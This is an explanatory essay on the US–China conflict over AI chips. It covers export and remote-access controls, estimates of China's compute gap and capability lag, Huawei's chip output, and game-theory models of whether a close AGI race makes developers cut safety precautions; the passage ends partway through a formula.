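# Chips, AI timelines and conflict: does a rival's access to chips drive a race to AGI, and would expecting AGI soon make the chip conflict worse?

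## What is the chip conflict, and what do AI timelines have to do with it?

The chip conflict is the struggle between the United States and China over the specialised computer chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2022, the US government has restricted which of these chips, and which machines for making them, companies may sell to China. China has responded with restrictions of its own, mostly on minerals, and with a large effort to depend less on American technology. One of several reasons Americans give for the US restrictions is that access to chips may determine who first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. The strength of that reason depends a good deal on how soon AGI will arrive, which nobody knows.

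### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the input text or image. An AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once. Developers need these chips both to train models and to run them. In training, the chip computes the model's prediction of the next piece of a text, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, then repeats this for trillions of pieces of text. Running the finished model, called inference, computes answers without changing the weights.

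Rough arithmetic shows why the number of chips matters so much. Training takes about six operations per weight per token (a word or part of one), so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. Nvidia's H200, a chip that the two governments have spent much of 2026 arguing about, can do perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One H200 would need about 475 years to train the model, while ten thousand would need about 17 days if engineers could wire them together well enough to work as one machine.

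Inference takes much less computation per token than training, about two operations per weight, but the chip has to read all 100 billion weights from memory for every token it produces. At one byte per weight, the H200's memory is fast enough to do that about 48 times a second. Operators ease this limit by serving many users in the same pass. Fast memory therefore matters as much as fast arithmetic, and a chip that falls short in training may still do well enough at inference. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the Chinese technology analyst Chen Jing as saying that processors from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks.

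No country makes the most advanced chips alone. Nvidia, in California, designs the H200 but owns no chip factories, so TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it in Taiwan. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. The stacks of fast memory beside the processor come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The US government can interfere at nearly every step, including those abroad, because US law claims authority over foreign-made chips that use American technology. China's chipmakers have no EUV machines, and Xiang Ligang, another analyst in Tao's article, named the most advanced lithography equipment as a remaining bottleneck. China's strength is in raw materials. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in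 products such as high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual explanation for why the conflict is over chips rather than data or algorithms. Compute, the computing capacity available to train and run AI, is detectable because large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable because a government can stop a shipment, and quantifiable because engineers can count operations. Algorithms have these properties to a lesser degree; a researcher can carry one across a border in their head. Ansari also cautions that export controls assume somebody can check where a chip ends up after its sale and who is using it, but provide no means of checking.

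### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive work, so it lies beyond AGI. The US government has begun to use the word differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, uses "super intelligence (SI)" for what nearly everyone else calls "AI" in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An "SI chip" is just an AI chip, so the phrase isn't evidence that the government expects superintelligence soon.

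AI timelines are beliefs about how soon AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and "short" timelines put it within a few years. A single date is a poor way to state such a belief, because two officials could both name 2036 as their best guess while one puts a 25 per cent chance on AGI before 2030 and the other 2 per cent. That is a sharp disagreement for chip policy, since decisions are more urgent if AGI is likelier to arrive early.

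Much of the disagreement about timelines is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, treats it as a spectrum. At the low end, AI writes code and tunes chip operations, as it has for years at leading labs. At the far end, models build their successors with no people involved, which Rhodium judges not yet possible but perhaps near. Nobody has settled whether reaching the far end would give the front-runner a decisive lead or whether the effects would spread gradually. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could widen. A lab needs chips both to train the next model and to run the copies of the current one that are doing the research.

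### The ladder

Hostile acts over chips form a rough ladder of escalation: export licensing and bans, limits on remote access, counter-bans, smuggling and the policing of it, cyber sabotage, blockade and war. A government can skip steps.

Export bans are the oldest part of the chip conflict. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China and licenses sales of the H200, which is one grade below them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. But Beijing had begun to restrict imports of the H200 to make Chinese companies less dependent on American suppliers. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping,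 without giving a reason. Beijing, as well as Washington, has therefore limited Chinese companies' access to American chips.

Limits on remote access address a gap in the bans. A developer in Beijing can rent chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them without any chip entering China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H200 scores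 about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. That many would take about seven and a half months to train the 100-billion-weight model above, and more than sixty years to train one that needed a hundred times as many operations. The threshold allows a fair amount of ordinary use but very little training at the frontier. Data centres networked to work as a unit count together, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

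China's counter-bans restrict supplies that American industry needs. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for certain rare earths. In October 2025 it dramatically widened those controls and added lithium-battery technology and some industrial diamonds, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October controls also covered goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths. The United States had already claimed a similar kind of jurisdiction abroad in its chip controls. Rare-earth magnets go into electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, so a dispute about AI chips can hurt carmakers as well as AI labs.

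The best-known suspected smuggling case in late 2026 involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal side. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through its territory to Malaysia. Policing smuggling also affects countries that have no part in the rivalry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that the US will consider import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries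 that tolerate evasion.

The steps above this point on the ladder are, as far as the public knows, still hypothetical between the United States and China. Cyber sabotage might mean corrupting a rival's training run or damaging the power and cooling of its data centres. A blockade would most likely mean Chinese ships and aircraft cutting off Taiwan, and with it TSMC's exports. War could start over Taiwan or with a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to answer an imminent assault. Governments can reverse the lower steps, but they can't undo a strike on a chip factory. Washington and Beijing can suspend or reinstate trade measures by publishing an official notice, and they did so several times in November 2026 alone.

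### What is in force in December 2026

The United States still bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. It licenses H200 sales case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the United States, and it controls exports of chipmaking equipment, including EUV machines. The remote-access rule is in force, but data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, and foreign factories face stricter checks before they make advanced chips for Chinese designers. On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom sales need special permission.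 The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends until January 10, 2027 a rule that would extend the list's restrictions to affiliates of the companies on it. China restricts H200 imports and, according to Global Rift, still requires the April 2025 licences for seven rare earths. It has suspended its October 2025 controls until January 10, 2027. It has also suspended until January 27 a near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, as People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported.

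Washington and Beijing extended their truce on November 9. Washington announced the remote-access rule on November 16, and China's Ministry of Commerce objected the next day. A week later, Beijing still prolonged the suspension of its mineral ban, so at least in this case, it did not match Washington's escalation.

### Three questions that people run together

The first question is whether China would try harder to build AGI if it had more chips, and whether American labs would then hurry and take more risks. The second is whether a government that expects AGI in three years would escalate the chip conflict faster than the same government would if it expected AGI in thirty. The third is whether the chip controls would outlast a stall in algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. If methods stopped improving and AGI moved further off,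 the controls might lose their purpose, or they might turn out to have served other purposes all along.

A hearing of the US Senate's banking committee on December 3, 2026 shows that people can want to keep American chips from China without wanting to win a race to AGI. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). On that view, chips matter because the race does. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development, which suggests that winning a race is not her aim. Yet she was just as firm that China's military should not get to use American AI technology. Her argument doesn't depend on AGI, and it would still hold if AI progress stalled. If enough of the support for chip controls resembles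 Warren's, AI timelines explain less of the chip conflict than the talk of a race suggests.

Other people's views depend mostly on their AI timelines. Rhodium describes one camp, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and many China hawks, who believe the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute, so every month of delay in tightening controls does harm. In the other camp, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies reply that tighter controls would only speed up China's path to self-reliance. Both claims could be true, because controls might hold Chinese developers back for the next three years and also leave China with a stronger chip industry in ten. Someone who thinks the next three years will decide the outcome will care about the first effect and much less about the second.

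None of this requires the forecast to be right. If an official thinks that a new control would cause a loss of 10 units, but would avert a loss of 100 if AGI arrives soon, they will approve it whenever they put the chance of early AGI above 10 per cent, even if the true chance is 1 per cent. The other side then has to deal with the control, whatever forecast led to it. In its objection of November 17, China's Ministry of Commerce complained of interference in normal trade and disruption to chip supply chains. It could have made the same complaint even if no one in Beijing expected AGI this century.

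The belief that AGI is close could worsen the conflict even if the two governments don't share it. If Beijing thinks Washington believes AGI is close, it may prepare for what Washington might do as a result, such as sabotage. Washington could then mistake those preparations for China getting ready for a race. A false forecast can also have lasting effects. A Chinese chip factory built because of American controls will still be there in 2040, whether or not AGI has arrived by then.

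## How far do chips decide who can compete for AGI?

Compute improves AI at several points, and the training run is the most familiar. As developers put more compute into training, the model's errors shrink, but each improvement takes more compute than the last. In a typical fit, ten times as much compute removes roughly 30 per cent of the error that training can remove. The gain therefore depends more on the ratio between two amounts of compute than on the difference, so going from 100,000 chips to 200,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Since 2010, the developers of the most notable models have increased their training compute about fourfold a year.

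Experiments need compute too. Before a lab commits its largest cluster to one run for months, it tests ideas on small models. Suppose it tries 300 ideas, each using 1 per cent of the compute of the final run. The experiments then use three times as much compute as the final run. A lab with a sixth of the compute can try 50 ideas, or try all 300 on smaller models, whose results less reliably predict what will work at full scale.

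Chips also limit how many copies of a model a lab can run. Take the 100-billion-weight model described earlier, which ten thousand H200s could train in 17 days. At two operations per weight for each token, one H200 serving many copies at once can produce about 2,000 tokens a second. If each copy works at 50 tokens a second, the cluster that trained the model can run up to 400,000 copies of it. The real number would be lower because each copy needs some memory of its own. A rival with a sixth of the chips can run only a sixth as many copies, whereas in training, diminishing returns reduce the effect of having fewer chips. A compute gap therefore matters more once AI copies do much of the research.

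The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published a statement concluding that compute is likely to be the decisive factor in the competition with China. Whether that is right depends on how large the compute gap is, how much it delays the side that is behind, and how easily that side can get around it.

### How large is the compute gap?

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and estimated use of Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. The second estimate relied on a lot of guessing, as its author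 admitted, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks.

Large American cloud providers own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI data cited in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*.

Rhodium Group defines the gap a little differently, as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. It tested two policies. Under strict enforcement, Washington stops remote access and smuggling, and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap then doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 if China's chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 if production grows fast. Under a transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. The gap then peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3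 by 2030, again depending on Chinese production. Rhodium thinks something between the two policies is more likely than either.

Enforcement could double the gap because smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's compute, according to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Without those chips, a sixfold gap would become roughly twelvefold. In practice the gap would widen less than this at first, since chips already smuggled into China would stay there and enforcement would mostly stop new ones. Licensed H200s have added little so far. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have been delivered to mainland China, and an H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so they add 1 or 2 per cent to China's total. The 600,000 that were waiting in Hong Kong in November would have added more than a fifth.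 If the United States exported three million H200s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, China would gain more compute than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

All of these numbers are uncertain, especially those for rented chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of a South China Morning Post story, put Chinese remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, a forecast made before the November rule on remote access. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The upper bound is surely too high, since it would mean Chinese companies were renting more than half of the chips that the big American providers own, but no public data rule it out.

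Smuggled chips are nearly as hard to count. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, that would be roughly a million H100s. Together with a million rented chips, they would make up about three-quarters of ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million, while Grunewald suggests half. Either China now has well over 2.7 million, or one of the figures is too high.

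### One data centre from above

One data centre is easier to check than a whole country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used high-resolution satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings. The units have to remove the heat from the chips, so their type, size and number indicate how much power the chips can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, about 286 megawatts in all. Three of them appeared to be running, because coloured ghosts left by the fan blades in one image showed that they were turning.

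Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips would have filled the racks, allowing four months between sale and installation. That gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, is the world's largest and has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site. A training run that takes Colossus 2 a hundred days would take Horinger nearly four years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than double its current capacity. Cottier and Bye's broad search of other Chinese sites found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

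The shortage is mostly one of chips and not of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than a thousand Chinese data centres and counted over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 in the United States. That is a ratio of 2.3, far below any estimate of the compute gap. (They also found that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, which is a reason to be careful with all such totals.)

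### From a gap to a lag

How many months behind does a gap of 6 or 12 put China? Suppose the leader's effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt) times as large. Suppose the follower always has 1/G as much. The follower will have what the leader has today once growth has multiplied its own effective compute by G. That takes L years, where e^(gL) = G, so

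L = ln(G) / g

Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. A common estimate for language models is that algorithms get about three times as efficient each year. Together these make effective compute grow about tenfold a year, so the growth rate g is ln(10), or about 2.3. A sixfold gap then means a lag of 1.79 / 2.3 = 0.78 years, or a little over nine months. A twelvefold gap means a lag of 2.48 / 2.3 = 1.08 years, or about thirteen months.

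In the formula, each doubling of the compute gap adds ln(2) / 2.3 years, or about three and a half months, to the lag, however large the gap already is. Halving China's compute therefore has the same effect on the lag as doubling America's. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy that pairs export controls, which restrict China's supply, with industrial policy, which expands America's.

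Applied to Rhodium's scenarios, with the same growth rate throughout, the formula gives these lags:

| Scenario | Year | Compute gap | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement, before it takes effect | 2027 | 6 | 9 months |
| Strict enforcement, after it takes effect | 2027 | 12 | 13 months |
| Strict enforcement, slow growth in Chinese chips | 2030 | 17 | 15 months |
| Strict enforcement, fast growth in Chinese chips | 2030 | 5 | 8 months |
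| Transactional policy, peak | 2027 | 7 | 10 months |
| Transactional policy, slow growth in Chinese chips | 2030 | 5 | 8 months |
| Transactional policy, fast growth in Chinese chips | 2030 | 3 | 6 months |

The tightest and loosest outcomes for China are nine months apart. How much that gap matters depends on what happens during it.

The formula assumes that both sides have the same algorithms at the same time. If American methods took half a year to reach Chinese labs, those labs' lag would be about three months longer. Sharing algorithms roughly halves the lag at Horinger. It has about as much compute as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024, so in chips alone it is 27 months behind. But anyone who trains a model there today has the algorithms of late 2026, so the formula gives a lag of about 14 months for its 14-fold compute gap.

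Another assumption is that each side puts all of its compute, or at least the same share of it, into one run. But American compute is split among several rival labs and hundreds of millions of users. Suppose the largest American run uses 5 per cent of American compute, and the largest Chinese run uses 15 per cent of China's. A twelvefold national gap then becomes a fourfold gap between the two runs, and the lag falls from thirteen months to seven. A government determined to build AGI could pool its chips to achieve this, though Beijing may not want to. Chips used in one giant run can't serve customers or test new ideas.

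The formula also assumes g is the same for both sides. That is reasonable while people do the research and publish much of it, but much less reasonable if AI does the research in secret. The side with more chips could then run more automated researchers and improve its algorithms faster, which would increase G.

A short lag doesn't necessarily mean the race is close. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, g would double and every lag in the table would halve. But the follower would still have a twelfth of the leader's effective compute, and the leader would make twice as much progress in each month of the lag. Slower algorithmic progress would lengthen the lags.

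### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of ability. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The formula gives a longer lag, nine months, for a gap of 6. A seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 4, so Chinese developers have done as well as the formula would predict if they had a quarter of American compute instead of a sixth. This comparison is loose because neither the gap nor the growth rate has been constant since 2023. The index also covers only models that people outside the lab can test, so it would not show a lead that an American lab kept private.

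On other measures, the gap looks much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence found 6 per cent in June, down from 9 in May and an average of 10 to 15 over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. These are differences in test scores, and they don't show how far one country is behind the other in time. A 3-point gap is about five weeks of progress if the best score rises by 30 points a year, but a full year if the leading models already score 95 and gain only 3 points a year.

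Even an index built for the purpose can give different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by 8 points on average. At 14 points a year, that would be about seven months, but when Epoch AI measured the delay directly, it got four. One reason such figures differ is that labs release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that matching the Chinese model to the American model scoring just below it overstates the lag, while matching it to the one just above understates it. The paper prefers to fit a smooth line to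 each country's models and compare the lines. A lag of four to seven months is probably about right for 2026, but these estimates are too rough to give it to the week.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, but at parity with China in AI models. That parity doesn't necessarily mean chips matter little, because Chinese labs have had substitutes for having their own chips, and some of those substitutes depend on American companies.

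China can also get compute by smuggling chips or renting them remotely, so estimates that count only its own chips overstate the gap. A fair estimate of G already includes the smuggled and rented chips. Smuggling and remote access weaken the link between export controls and compute more than the link between compute and capability.

Distillation, by contrast, lets a lab do more with the compute it has. The lab sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. Suppose a Chinese lab collects a million worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each from an American lab's model. Training the 100-billion-weight model on those 5 billion tokens takes 3 × 10^21 operations, about twelve minutes on the cluster that needed 17 days for the original training. The American lab has already paid for the expensive part, finding out how to get a model to solve such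 problems.

Distillation only works if someone else has already built a stronger model and the distiller can use it. It can help a lab copy breakthroughs soon after others make them, but it can't get a lab to AGI first. If the leader stopped offering its best models to the public, the distiller would have nothing recent to copy. So a lag of four to seven months is better evidence of how well Chinese labs can follow than of how well they would do if they had to lead.

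In November 2026, Washington and the American labs began to cut off several of these substitutes at once, which makes 2027 a rough natural experiment. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually takes six months between major releases but expects to take twelve or more if it loses all of its overseas compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. This roughly matches the formula, by which doubling the gap should add three or four months to a lag that has recently been four to seven. If Chinese models were still only four months behind at the end of 2027, with the rules enforced, that would seriously weaken the case that chips are decisive.

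Efficient methods also help Chinese labs, though perhaps not for long. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American labs as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese firms take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. If a Chinese lab found a way to train with half the compute and American labs didn't adopt it, the effective gap would halve and the lag would fall by three and a half months. But Chinese labs release many of their models openly, so American labs can study them. Once both sides use a method, both speed up and G is the same as before.

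### Can Huawei fill the gap?

American enforcement can't simply cut off the supply of Huawei's chips, but there are far too few of them to replace Nvidia's. Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI's longer study of the same question projects that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much less powerful, so the totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older.

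Memory currently limits China's production of AI chips. Fast AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their export in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also obtained over $40 billion worth of smuggled memory, ten times the amount it gets from Chinese suppliers, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

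Even on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028. Rhodium's most favourable result for China under strict enforcement is a fivefold gap in 2030. That therefore looks hard to reach unless other Chinese chipmakers contribute a great deal or much of Nvidia's output goes outside the United States.

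Huawei's Ascend chips are less useful for training than their specifications suggest because of problems with their software. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. These problems may not be permanent, since every lab forced to train on Huawei's chips will find bugs for Huawei to fix. Epoch AI has argued that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips, at a higher cost, when they can't get Western ones. Huawei also partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking far more of them into one fast network than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in the system due at the end of 2026, against 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. How much this helps depends on the job and the software, because data crossing the larger network can hit bottlenecks.

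Running models is an easier job for Huawei's chips. The company makes two versions of the Ascend 950. One is for reading the user's input, a task that is mostly arithmetic, so it uses cheaper, slower memory. The other is for writing the answer and has fast memory. At an assumed price of $20,000, this second version offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. DeepSeek says the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). A lab with enough of these chips could also use them to run automated researchers. But Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei can build with Chinese high-bandwidth memory to provide only 3.2 per cent as much total memory speed as Nvidia's output in 2028, and memory speed is the measure on which Huawei does best.

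## In theory, does a rival with more chips make the race more dangerous?

With more chips, China would be closer behind the United States. The theory deals with the danger that somebody builds a very powerful AI without enough precautions, and it causes a disaster that hurts both countries. Researchers have modeled such races mathematically since at least 2013, and they disagree about how a close rival affects that danger. In some models, a close rival makes the leader careless, so withholding chips makes everyone safer. In others, the rival that has fallen behind takes the biggest risks.

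### Why a close race makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

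Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is s(1 − e). So the follower cuts corners and overtakes whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. If the teams are tied, each undercuts the other on safety until neither takes any precautions.

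To bring in chips, suppose each doubling of the compute gap adds 0.2 to the leader's advantage Δ. The 0.2 is invented, so only the pattern in these results matters:

| Compute gap | Leader's advantage Δ | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.72 | 28% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 48% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 68% | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Extra chips for China raise the danger in every row where there is any danger. They also hurt China itself unless they put it in the lead. At an enmity of 0.5, narrowing the gap from 6 to 3 lowers China's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.32, because the United States still wins but takes less care.

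The result depends heavily on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Under that assumption, the follower's willingness to cut corners makes the leader hurry, but nothing the follower builds is dangerous in itself.

### When both sides would rather hold back

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give each country a simpler choice. It can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or accelerate by putting less into reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added danger.

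When the other country holds back, accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning over losing. Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. Accelerating is then worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 before the danger, and the payoffs to one country are:

| What the countries do | Payoff if the danger costs 10 | Payoff if the danger costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
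| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, the other holds back | 74 | 44 |
| It holds back, the other accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both accelerate and get 50, though they would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger lowers each payoff by 40, a country does better to hold back if the other does, but it should still accelerate if the other accelerates, because the danger is there anyway and only the prize is still at stake. Both holding back and both accelerating are then stable outcomes, because neither country gains by changing course alone. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will.

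This model treats the two countries as identical, but a chip gap is easy to add. A country's incentive to accelerate depends on how much doing so improves its chance of winning. Suppose China has a twelfth of the compute and could raise its chance only from 2 to 5 per cent. That is worth 0.03 × 80 = 2.4, well below even the smaller loss from danger, which is 10. The United States, going from 98 to 99 per cent, would gain 0.8. Neither country now wants to accelerate if the other holds back, whereas with equal chips both did. A large lead therefore makes restraint possible, but both countries will still accelerate if each expects the other to, however wide the gap. More chips for China could bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

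### How soon the race ends

The same chip gap may be fairly harmless in a long race and dangerous in a short one. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race that takes a given number of rounds. The players share some revenue in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A player who ignores safety moves faster and saves money, but may suffer a setback that wipes out all its gains. Some players are always safe, some never are, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, players imitate whichever strategy earns the most.

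In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the revenue is 4 a round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, so the players care almost entirely about speed. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so they care about revenue.

Suppose reckless players move one and a half times as fast as careful ones. In the short race, the group does better if everyone is careful once the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent. But careful play spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 per cent. The 3 is the ratio of the two players' winnings, added up over one careful and one reckless opponent. A reckless player wins the whole prize against the careful opponent and half against the reckless one, while a careful player wins half against the careful opponent and nothing against the reckless one. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone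 cuts corners even though they would all be better off if everyone were careful.

In the long race, careful play survives even when the risk is much lower. If reckless players have a 10 per cent chance of being caught in each round, the payoffs imply that players who copy their opponent's last move displace reckless ones once the risk passes about 25 per cent, because enough rounds remain for retaliation to hurt. Han and colleagues also found that players in a long race can be too cautious, passing up risks that would have benefited society.

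Abraham and colleagues also have a version of their model with a clock. AGI arrives each year with probability h, and until then the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Let C be a country's yearly return when both hold back, and F its return when it alone accelerates. Restraint is stable if

[h / (1 − h)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

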